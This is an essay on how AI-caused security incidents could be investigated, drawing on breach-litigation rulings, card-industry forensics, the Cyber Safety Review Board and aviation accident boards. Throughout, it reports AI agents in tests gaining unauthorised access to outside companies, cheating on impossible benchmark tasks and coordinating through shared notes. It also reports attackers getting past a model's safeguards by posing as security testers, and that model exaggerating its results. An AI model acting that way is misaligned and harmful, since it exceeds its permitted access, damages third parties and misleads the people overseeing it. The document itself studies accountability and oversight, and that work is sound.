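Much of what Hugging Face did in July was routine. It spotted an intruder, shut it out, called in forensic specialists and rebuilt its servers, as companies do after ordinary break-ins. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to this work, Special Publication 800-61. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote it for the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. When the previous edition came out in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and companies could usually deal with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

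### A normal breach inquiry

An inquiry starts with detection. Monitoring software filters a huge stream of events down to the few that people can examine, and staff decide whether those meet the company's definition of an incident. Outsiders can also report incidents. Nelson and colleagues want every organisation to have a way of receiving such reports, such as a complaint that one of its machines is attacking someone else's. A developer whose agents have escaped should expect a complaint like this. Hugging Face couldn't complain to the developer at first because it didn't know whose agents they were.

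Containment comes next, and it can conflict with learning more. Some responders steer the intruder into a sealed-off system to watch it. Nelson and colleagues advise them to consult the legal department first, since the intruder may break into something else in the meantime. Watching is riskier when the intruder is an AI agent as fast as those in July.

Responders should also search machines that the intruder might have reached, not just those they know it reached, or the incident may continue elsewhere. OpenAI didn't search widely enough after the July 4 compromise of Artifactory because the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board.

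Companies don't keep a formal chain of custody for every incident, because most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. Nelson and colleagues leave each company to weigh the chance of a prosecution against the cost of storing the evidence, but they expect responders to record their actions and protect those records either way. If another company's model might have caused the incident, a formal chain of custody is worth keeping from the first hour, because the two companies may later disagree about what happened.

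Responders then work out the order of events, the weaknesses the intruder used and any underlying cause. The company checks its backups for signs of tampering and should fix the cause before returning a restored machine to service. At the end, it writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. Nelson and colleagues want companies to share many of those lessons as soon as they learn them.

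### Why the harmed company leads, and why it hires through lawyers

The harmed company usually leads the investigation because most of the evidence is on its machines and the attacker isn't available for questions. It also has to tell customers and regulators what was lost. It often brings in an outside forensic firm, usually through its outside lawyers. *3 Ways To Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (Jennings and Johnson, 2021) describes the normal arrangement, in which the lawyers direct the firm's investigation and report.

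Companies do this because customers often sue after a breach, and a frank report on what went wrong would help them win. US law can protect the report in two ways. The work-product rule covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confential communications made to get or give legal advice. If either applies, the company can normally withhold the report from the people suing it. Two rulings show how easily a company can lose that protection.

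Since 2015, the US bank Capital One had kept the security firm Mandiant under contract to respond quickly to a breach. The bank confirmed a breach in July 2019 and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the bank and its lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The work and the payment terms stayed the same, but Mandiant would now take directions from the lawyers and deliver its report to them.

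Capital One's customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), ordered the bank to give it to them. The court accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits when Mandiant started work, but Capital One couldn't show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuits had been expected. Mandiant's old and new contracts were almost identical, and the bank had classed the original retainer as a "business critical" expense. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant had received the report, which suggested that the bank needed it for more than its legal defence.

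The law firm Clark Hill made a different argument and lost. Hackers attacked the firm in September 2017, and its client Guo Wengui sued after confidential information about him became public. Clark Hill said it had run two separate investigations, one by its usual security supplier, eSentire, to deal with the attack itself, and one by a second firm, Duff & Phelps, which worked only for the lawyers.

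In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found little support for this in the record. eSentire had apparently produced no findings, and its investigative work seemed to stop when Duff & Phelps arrived two days into the attack. The Duff & Phelps report included pages of advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The court ordered Clark Hill to hand over the report and related material. It also made the firm answer questions about how the attack had happened, which the firm had refused to do on the ground that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants.

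Both courts left companies a way to protect a report. In the Clark Hill ruling, the court contrasted the case with one involving the retailer Target, which ran an ordinary investigation to learn how its breach had happened and a separate one for its lawyers. In another case, a court protected a Mandiant report for the credit agency Experian, partly because Experian had not given the full report to its own incident response team.

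This is a strange thing to reward, because the response team could have made the most use of the report. These rulings give lawyers reason to ask for a narrow report with no security advice and few readers, or for no written report at all. Capital One warned that the order would also push companies to stop keeping a forensic firm on call, or to hire an unfamiliar one after a breach. The judge replied that companies could use separate firms, contracts or teams. JD Supra's *Capital One Court Sends Mixed Signals* also describes conflicting incentives for companies that plan ahead, but says simple precautions may resolve them. However, running two investigations is easier for a bank than for a small company.

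The problem is worse when two companies need each other's findings. If a harmed company gives its forensic report to the developer, a court may take that as evidence that the report had a practical purpose beyond helping the lawyers. The developer faces the same risk if it shares its own analysis. OpenAI used CrowdStrike both to check its technical findings and to assist its lawyers, which could raise the question that Clark Hill faced. Raw logs are safer to share because companies create them in the ordinary course of business, so they have no work-product protection to lose. Two companies that expect to sue each other might therefore still share logs and file hashes, then analyze them separately.

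### The payment-card investigators

The card industry has dealt with part of this problem by contract. A shop that loses customers' card numbers is a victim, but it is also under suspicion because its weak security may have exposed other people to fraud. Card brands such as Visa and Mastercard can require the shop to hire a forensic firm from an approved list. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program Guide* (2021) describes how these investigations work, and the council's *Qualification Requirements For PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs)* (2019) cover the investigators' independence.

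| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who triggers the investigation? | Each card brand decides when a company must hire an investigator. A brand can also hire one itself. |
| Who pays? | Normally the company under investigation, at a price it negotiates with the forensic firm. |
| Who directs the work? | The forensic firm. Its contract must bar the company from directing or controlling the investigation. |
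| Who receives the report? | The company, the affected card brands and the banks that handle the company's card payments. A preliminary report is due within five business days of the start, and the final one within ten business days of the end. |
| Which relationships disqualified a firm in 2019? | Having assessed the company against the main card-security standard, or done certain related work for it, in the past three years. Supplying the company with other products or services, with a few exceptions such as taking part in incident exercises. |

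The company pays for the investigation, but under the 2019 rules it could not have a right to change or approve the findings, or keep the investigators away from staff they reasonably needed to talk to. The card brands can ask for drafts and working papers, and can reject a report that doesn't meet the requirements. The council collects feedback on each forensic firm and can remove a poor performer from its list for three years. The company has to agree in advance that the card brands will read the report, whereas a company that hires investigators through its lawyers can choose who reads it.

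A company may still keep one of these firms on retainer. The council allowed this in *Are PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs) permitted to enter into retainer-type agreements* (2017), if the firm still meets the independence rules. A retainer like Capital One's can therefore fit with an independent investigation, if the firm doesn't sell the company other services and someone besides the company also gets the report.

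The council has since loosened the independence rules. *Notable Updates Published to the PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program* describes the new rules as "more flexible". Investigators now confirm their independence case by case and disclose any real or apparent conflict in each report. The council says most of the programme's changes came from feedback from the forensic firms, which have an obvious interest in being eligible for more work. The card brands can at least judge a disclosed conflict for themselves, but only if they notice that it matters.

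The programme would translate fairly well to AI, with the developer in place of the shop. The developer would pay an investigating firm that it could not direct, and the harmed company would get the report at the same time as the developer. The three-year rule would be harder to copy because it might exclude groups that had recently tested the developer's models, and those groups have much of the relevant experience.

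The bigger difficulty is that nobody has the leverage over an AI developer that card brands have over shops, which agree to the brands' rules because they want to take cards. A large customer or a cloud provider could ask a developer for a similar promise, but Hugging Face would have been in the same position in July whether or not it was either. An agent can break into a company that has never dealt with the agent's developer and so has no contract to enforce.

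### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried a public version in 2021, when President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the country's transport accident board. *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an advisory body that brought together people from government and private companies to learn from cyber incidents. CISA managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk.

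The board completed three reviews, which Greene (2025) assesses in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the board. The first review examined a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software. The second covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that got into major companies with simple tricks. Greene thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice of subject because the industry already knew the group well and the board had little to add.

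The third report, from 2024, had the most effect. It examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers working for China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' accounts. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. Greene says the review uncovered serious errors that had not been public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

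In the Microsoft case, much as in the July intrusion, different organizations held different parts of the evidence. The US State Department first noticed the theft in its own email logs, but Microsoft held the evidence about the stolen signing key that had let the hackers in. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It corrected that explanation in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The victims could see that someone had read their email, but they could not test Microsoft's explanation themselves.

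Microsoft cooperated voluntarily. The board had no power to demand documents or testimony, and Greene expects another company to refuse eventually. He would give the board a limited power to compel cooperation, with outside approval for each use, and he thinks it would then rarely have to use that power. An AI developer might be more reluctant to cooperate than Microsoft was, because the records that best explain an agent's behaviour are also some of the developer's most valuable trade secrets.

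Board members also frequently had to step aside from reviews, because people who understood the technology often had ties to the companies involved. Greene suggests adding temporary voting members for each case. A board for AI incidents would probably need them even more, since many of the experts work for a few rival developers.

He considers the board's closeness to CISA, which also helps companies during attacks, perhaps the biggest design mistake. In late 2024, the board began reviewing intrusions into US telecoms companies by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, while CISA was still helping with the response. Companies worried that what they told CISA would reach the board. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not, and was astonished to find them more willing to share information with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA. A body that reviews AI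 incidents would do better to leave emergency help to another organization.

Greene also argues that a board should not start a review until the companies have contained the incident. For the July attack, that would have meant waiting until about July 29, long after the shortest-lived evidence had gone. A board that waits would therefore need a way to order companies to preserve evidence before the review starts.

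The board never finished its review of Salt Typhoon, the hackers who got into nine telecoms companies. It was the only independent body examining how they did it. In January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he cited the misuse of resources and a focus on national security. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the review was still in its early stages. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to have to start again.

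In May 2025, senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). By September 2025, the administration had not appointed any members, but it had left in force the order that created the board. In November 2026, lawmakers proposed a new cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### When the developer investigates its own customer

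The developer may be the first to notice when a customer misuses its model. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

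Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could act quickly because it saw one group's requests against many targets, while each target could see only its own part. Nelson and colleagues say that service providers in general can spot an attack early by comparing activity across customers.

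The developer's records can also overstate what happened. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results to the hackers, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The victims' logs are the best check on such claims too.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained almost no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file hashes, that other companies can search for in their own logs. Anthropic also did not name the victims. Other defenders therefore could not find out whether the group had attacked them or test the claim that it worked for China. According to the report, the group relied mostly on common, freely available hacking tools. This partly explains the omission, because hashes of those tools would have matched plenty of unrelated activity.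 Network addresses and dates would still have been useful, even if the hackers had since stopped using those addresses.

A developer may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as a victim's privacy or a police investigation. It can still give the full list of indicators to the affected companies and to a group that shares threat information within an industry, and publish a shorter list. For agents that act on their own, it should also describe how they behaved, because the next agent may use a different address and write its own tools but still leave notes for other agents in a shared folder.

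### When the source of the attack can answer questions

Victims of ordinary hackers can rarely question them, so they have to infer what the intruder wanted from what it touched. Hugging Face arrived at its theory about stolen test solutions this way, but after July 20 it could ask the company that had been running the agents. Few victims of a human attacker learn within days who attacked them and how the attack began.

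In NIST's guide, Nelson and colleagues describe this kind of cooperation, in which responders at partner organisations exchange technical details about an attack that affects them all, usually as peers with no authority over each other. This suits two victims of the same outsider, and it suited OpenAI and Hugging Face while both wanted to find stolen credentials and stop the agents. It is less suited to finding out why the agents attacked, because the answer might support a claim against OpenAI, and Hugging Face cannot order OpenAI to share its training records.

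Another difference is that the harmed company can't fix the cause by itself. After an ordinary breach, a company can find and repair the weakness that let the intruder in. Hugging Face could repair its dataset processing, but whatever made the models attack remained in OpenAI's training and test design. NIST's rule that the cause be fixed before a system goes back into service should therefore apply to the developer's tests as well as the victim's servers. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests before it had found the cause. The harmed company has no say in when the tests resume and can't check whether the fix works.

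Developers give some outsiders access, but they set the scope, terms and timing of the outsiders' work (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The victim of an ordinary breach also controls its investigation, for similar legal and financial reasons. But the victim is mostly investigating its own losses, while the developer is investigating harm to someone else.

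The developer may also be the only one who knows there is something to investigate. Nelson and colleagues tell companies to notify outsiders as laws and contracts require, but this may not help a victim that has no contract with the developer. OpenAI confirmed in September that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. According to Johnson, OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

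## How do transport accident boards investigate, and what carries over?

US law would not have let an airline wait as OpenAI did. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, after any accident and after certain serious incidents. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* lists those incidents specifically enough to leave little room for argument, including a fire in flight and the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. AI developers have no agreed list like this, as OpenAI pointed out when it defended its silence about the German wiki.

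### From the first call to the final report

The operator's duty to preserve evidence begins with the accident. Until the NTSB takes custody, the operator may move the wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. It must also keep the flight recorders, the maintenance records and every internal document about the accident until the board says otherwise. In an AI case, a similar rule would cover staff chat messages and alert tickets, even before the victim knew where to send a preservation notice.

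If the board decides to investigate, it appoints an investigator-in-charge and usually sends a team to the site. Each NTSB specialist leads a working group of people from the "parties", the organisations the NTSB has invited to help. After an airline accident, the parties usually include the airline, the crew's unions, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them all.

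The board can investigate without the parties' consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigators can enter the accident site, copy or take records, and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce evidence, and a federal court will enforce them. The board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence, whereas OpenAI made the equivalent decisions itself in July.

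Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed civil aircraft, or property that was on it, can go to prison for up to ten years. But the largest civil fine for breaking the board's rules on aviation investigations was only $1,850 in 2022, though each further day counts as a new violation. That fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, and the criminal offence would need rewriting to cover a deleted transcript.

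Each working group writes a factual report, and the parties in the group check it for errors before the board puts it in a public file called the docket. The board may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify under oath and the parties can question them. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the board's staff then write the analysis without the parties, though each party can submit its own account of the cause for the docket.

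The five board members debate the draft in public and vote on the probable cause. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, and the agency is not part of the FAA or the transport department. If the July inquiry had followed these rules, OpenAI could have corrected a wrong timestamp but could not have kept the models' training out of the report.

The board ends its investigation by recommending changes, but it cannot impose them. It can make recommendations earlier if the danger is urgent. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for finishing an investigation.

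### Keeping the conclusions out of damages suits

Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the events it describes. The facts themselves remain available. The board's regulations distinguish this report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, but litigants dispute which material belongs to which. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. The court still struck the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

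The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* argues that barring the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits gives companies a reason to tell the board everything, because people suing them have to prove the same facts with other evidence. It also concedes that lawyers on both sides use the reports to guide their cases, so the protection is only partial. The protection also doesn't cover criminal cases.

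Even so, the aviation statute works better than the rules for data breaches. Capital One and Clark Hill could have protected their forensic reports only by keeping them narrow and away from most of their own staff. The statute lets everyone read the report and restricts one use of it, which suits two companies that need each other's findings.

Copying the statute into AI law would make it hard for the harmed company to prove its case. After a plane crash, the victims' families can hire engineers to examine the wreckage. But if a board reported that OpenAI's training had caused the July attack, Hugging Face could not use the finding in court, and it could not repeat the analysis without OpenAI's models and training records. A fair version of the statute would have to give both sides access to the logs and test results behind the report.

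### Which country leads

When an aircraft crashes, its manufacturer is often in another country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets rules for investigating such accidents in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, but it can delegate all or part of the work to another country that agrees.

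Four other countries have the right to send a representative: the one where the aircraft is registered and those where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based. The companies take part through their governments. If a Boeing aircraft crashes in Asia, for example, the NTSB represents the United States and can bring Boeing's engineers as advisers under its supervision.

| Role in Annex 13 | Part in the investigation | Nearest equivalent in an AI incident |
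|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Leads, or delegates the lead | The harmed company's country |
| State of the operator | Sends a representative, with advisers proposed by the operator | The deployer's country |
| States of design and manufacture | Send representatives, with advisers proposed by the makers | The developer's country |
| State of registry | Sends a representative, and leads if the accident happened outside any country's territory | None, because there is no international register of models |
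| State whose citizens died or were seriously hurt | Sends an expert with more limited rights | A country whose residents' data the agents took |

The representatives can examine the wreckage, receive the documents and suggest questions for witnesses. They can even join the discussions about causes, which the NTSB doesn't let parties do in its domestic investigations. In return, they must share all the relevant information they have and not disclose the findings unless the country leading the investigation agrees.

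The leading country sends the other countries involved a draft and normally allows 30 days for comments. It must then either change the report or, if the commenting country wants, attach that country's comments. Readers can therefore see what the manufacturer's country disputed. The final report should come out within 12 months if possible. For accidents that attract wide attention, ICAO also recommends publishing a preliminary report of established facts within 30 days.

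Under such rules, Australia would have led the investigation of the breach at Services Australia, and the United States would have sent a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Annex 13 also requires the country of the aircraft's registry or operator to notify the country where a serious incident took place if that country is unaware of it. This would have helped Australia in August only if OpenAI had first told the US government, much as an American airline has to tell the NTSB.

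The rule about location would need adapting because, unlike a crashed aircraft, a company's servers may be in several countries, and investigators may not know at first which ones an agent accessed. When nobody can place an accident in any country's territory, Annex 13 gives the lead to the country where the aircraft is registered. The closest match in an AI case would probably be the developer's country, which outsiders are most likely to suspect of bias. It would be simpler to treat the harm as happening where the harmed company is based.

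One model can also harm organisations in several countries within weeks, as OpenAI's agents did in the United States, Germany and Australia. If each country investigated separately, investigators in all three would ask OpenAI for much of the same evidence. The power to delegate would let one country investigate for all three.

Getting the evidence is the harder problem. When an aircraft crashes, the wreckage and flight recorders usually land in the country leading the investigation, so its investigators can collect them. When an AI agent attacks a company in another country, the developer still holds the model's weights and transcripts. Annex 13 requires every country to give the leading country relevant information on request, but this duty falls on governments, which can pass on only what their own laws let them collect.

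Aviation is starting to face a milder version of this problem. On November 26, 2026, Annex 13 began to cover certain remotely piloted aircraft. Investigators' right of access to evidence now extends to the remote pilot's station, the data link and any recordings. The explanation for a crash in one country might be at a station in another.

### Why the manufacturer gets a seat

The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 in other forms of transport. It says the party system lets it investigate this many with the resources it has. The system also gives the board access to people who know how the aircraft works, and no public agency could keep such experts on staff for every model of aircraft. An agency couldn't do this for every AI model either, because the people who best understand a model's training usually work for the company that trained it.

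The rules are meant to limit the conflict of interest. Only the FAA has a right to be a party. The board can invite other organisations only if their staff, activities or products were involved and they can supply qualified technical people. A party's representative cannot hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers. Where practicable, the board also excludes people directly involved in the accident.

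Under these rules, OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal could all have been parties to the July inquiry. Hugging Face's engineers could have served even if the company was thinking of suing, though its lawyers could not have. METR and Redwood Research would not have qualified because they had no part in the events, so the board would have had to use them as outside experts. That role would arguably have suited them better, because they would have answered to the board and not to OpenAI.

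A party that reviews its own procedures after an accident must also tell the investigator-in-charge about the review and hand over the findings. The party can mark material as legally privileged but still has to submit it, and the board decides whether the investigation requires publishing it. Under this rule, investigators could have obtained CrowdStrike's findings from its work for OpenAI, including any that were privileged.

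The party system has had critics for decades. Salon (1999) noted that the people with the most money at stake in a crash were helping to determine its cause. Defenders replied that every party had a conflict of interest. They had a point, because an airline has good reason to object if the manufacturer tries to blame the pilots. An AI incident may have only two parties with much at stake, and one of them usually can't check what the other says about its model.

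Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, commissioned the research organisation RAND to study the problem. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the system usually worked well, but that its built-in conflicts could damage an investigation or appear to. They also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the board's ability to lead. Investigators without these resources have to rely more on the parties, as would a new AI board that could not run or inspect models itself.

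The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some experts still wanted the board to rely less on companies with a stake in the outcome and more on government laboratories and universities.

### The study that Boeing did not find

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators came to suspect that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited. They asked Boeing, a party to the investigation, to search for any information it had on heat in centre wing tanks. Boeing's commercial division said it had no test data on heat building up inside the 747's tank.

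In 1980, Boeing's military division had studied overheating in the same tank on the E-4B, a military version of the 747, for the US Air Force. *Transportation Safety* (1999), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, reconstructs what happened to the study. A Boeing librarian found it during a clear-out in December 1997, and the military division gave it to the Air Force, which the division considered the owner. The NTSB first heard of the study at a meeting in March 1999 and received the full text that June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

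Boeing's commercial division admitted that it should have found the study in 1996 and blamed human error for an incomplete search. Officials told GAO that, as far as they knew, nobody had withheld it on purpose. Boeing (1999) quoted its chief executive, Phil Condit, as saying, "It was a question of finding it."

Boeing and the NTSB disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Boeing thought the study would have been of limited use because the two aircraft had many internal differences. The NTSB said it would have saved valuable time, particularly because Boeing had at first insisted that the tank could not get hotter than a certain level, which later tests did not support. According to CBS News, investigators told Senate aides that the study could have led them to the fuel tanks immediately and spared them months of searching for evidence of a bomb or missile. They might also have used it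 after an earlier tank explosion, which killed eight people on a Philippine Airlines 737 in 1990.

An honest company can make the same mistake with AI records, as Anthropic did when it first searched its own transcripts. A subpoena might not have helped in either case, because the people answering it would have run the same incomplete search. Investigators need to be able to search the records themselves, and they should ask every division that might hold relevant records.

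### Punishing a party that talks

In March 2018, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation and signed the usual agreement not to release information about the crash. The NTSB complained after Tesla released crash data, but Tesla issued another statement around April 10. In a letter to Elon Musk, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the statement incomplete and its account of the cause speculative, and confirmed that the board had revoked Tesla's party status (NTSB, 2018).

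Tesla said it had withdrawn from the NTSB's investigation of a fatal Model X crash. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the company acted to pre-empt its removal and that leaving freed it to share information that could influence the public. A company that cares most about its public image could therefore benefit from losing party status. Tesla remained involved in two other NTSB investigations.

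The board handled Boeing differently in 2024. A panel called a door plug had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight that January. On June 25, a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The board let Boeing keep its party status but cut off its access to the investigation's information. AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement* adds that the board planned to subpoena the company to a hearing, where Boeing could not question the other parties. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) reports that the board was coordinating with the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating whether Boeing had broken a settlement over two fatal crashes.

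The sanction of losing access to the evidence matters to an aircraft maker because the board holds the wreckage and recorders. It would matter less to an AI developer, which already has the weights and transcripts, and would affect the harmed company much more. An AI board would therefore need another way to discipline developers, such as larger fines.

The rule of silence would have stopped OpenAI from publishing its explanation of the agents' motives on July 21, when it had much less evidence than it had by August. But the rule could also delay urgent advice, because NTSB parties need approval before they send customers information about an investigation. If that requirement had applied to Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens, the board would have had to approve it within hours.

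### When the government has a stake

Annex 13 requires an accident investigation authority to be independent of the aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere, and South Korea's experience shows why. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed on its belly at Muan airport, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board.

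The board that investigated was part of the transport ministry, which was also responsible for aviation safety and airports. The structure's design was one of the main questions, so the ministry had an interest in what the board found. In July 2025, the board planned to present findings about the engines that pointed to a pilot error, but it called off the briefing after victims' families objected. The engine findings may well have been right, but the families had good reason to be suspicious when the first detailed findings blamed the dead pilots and not the ministry.

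Public bodies have similar conflicts of interest over AI. The UK AI Security Institute has investigated unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests, so it could not credibly lead an independent inquiry into those incidents. A government department that relies on a developer's models, or promotes the domestic industry, would also have reason to favour some findings.

### Where AI differs from aviation

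The NTSB doesn't investigate crimes, so if an accident turns out to be a criminal act, the police or the FBI take over. With AI, investigators may not know for some time whether they are dealing with a crime. Hugging Face didn't know when it reported the July intrusion to law enforcement.

The same uncertainty caused trouble in the TWA 800 case, where the FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's. In notes from the time, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*, a critic accused the FBI of "risking hundreds of lives" because about a hundred other aircraft had the same wiring. The FBI, which eventually found no crime, defended its work but changed its policies on cooperating with other agencies.

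Annex 13 suggests having a court official carry the flight recorder to the laboratory, so that it stays in legal custody while safety investigators read it. AI logs are easier to share because police and safety investigators can each have an identical copy. The safety inquiry therefore doesn't have to wait for the police to decide whether anyone meant to cause harm.

**Copyable but secret evidence.** A developer can copy its transcripts for investigators and go on working, whereas wreckage is hard to move and only one group can have it at a time. But a leaked copy can't be recovered. The NTSB already has a procedure for trade secrets. A company marks what it considers confidential, and the board can publish that material only if it's needed to support a key finding, a recommendation or the statement of the cause, and only after giving the company at least ten days' notice. This procedure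 would work for training records and test results but not for the model's weights, because publishing them would give the model away. A board could instead test the model on the developer's premises and publish the results.

**Systems that keep changing.** A developer may update a model before the first interview, but a saved copy stays unchanged, as a wrecked aircraft does. The model still in use is like other aircraft of the same type, which keep flying during an investigation. Investigators can rerun the saved copy hundreds of times from just before the harmful act, which nobody can do with a crash.

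The more serious problem is that investigations are slow. OpenAI had described a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by September 9, less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. If an AI investigation took the NTSB's usual 12 to 24 months, it might finish after everyone had stopped using the model. An AI board would have to rely heavily on recommendations issued before the investigation ended, as the NTSB did in December 1996, when it called for changes to the 747's fuel tanks five months after the TWA explosion.

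The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order airlines to make them. After the TWA recommendations, the FAA issued several binding directives, although it did not propose a broader rule until October 1999. The FAA also certifies aircraft designs, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate. No US agency certifies AI models in the same way. Unless lawmakers gave a regulator the power to enforce them, an AI board's recommendations would have to depend on pressure from customers, insurers and publicity.

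Researchers met much the same objection when they proposed copying aviation for cybersecurity. In a 2021 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler argued that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully with voluntary investigations. They wanted fact-finding kept separate from fault-finding, as in aviation. The Cyber Safety Review Board had neither subpoena power nor a regulator backing it, so its troubles are weak evidence of how a body with the NTSB's full powers would do.

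There may be too many incidents to investigate the way transport boards do. At the rate Anthropic found in its first review, 28 million cybersecurity test runs a year would produce about 1,200 intrusions into real systems, which is as many cases as the NTSB handles in all of aviation. The true number could be far lower, since a later, much larger scan by Anthropic found no further incidents as serious.

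The NTSB keeps its workload manageable by investigating only selected road accidents and asking for immediate notice of specific aviation events rather than every fault. An AI board could similarly require notice whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and investigate in depth only the cases that caused serious harm or showed something new. The July intrusion would have met both criteria. A few stray posts on a chemistry class's wiki would probably have gone into a database, where investigators could later look for patterns across developers.

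## How independent can an investigator be when the developer grants the access?

OpenAI had no accident board to answer to in July, so it chose its own outside investigators and negotiated terms with them. It reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee on contract to METR. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 and for August 15 and 16, for a total of six days on site.

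### The terms of the July review

OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13. It told Wijk and colleagues that a model had first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. This period suits a study of the Hugging Face attack, but it excluded the May message boards and the later attacks on OpenAI's own network from the review.

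The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six are close to questions in METR's own framework. OpenAI added the one about ExploitGym. That was reasonable, since impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but it also suited OpenAI, because other people had built the benchmark and could share the blame. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

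OpenAI agreed at the outset that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The reviewers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. The reviewers also first calculated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their running time on the message board to container resets. They thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the correction.

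METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted the free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

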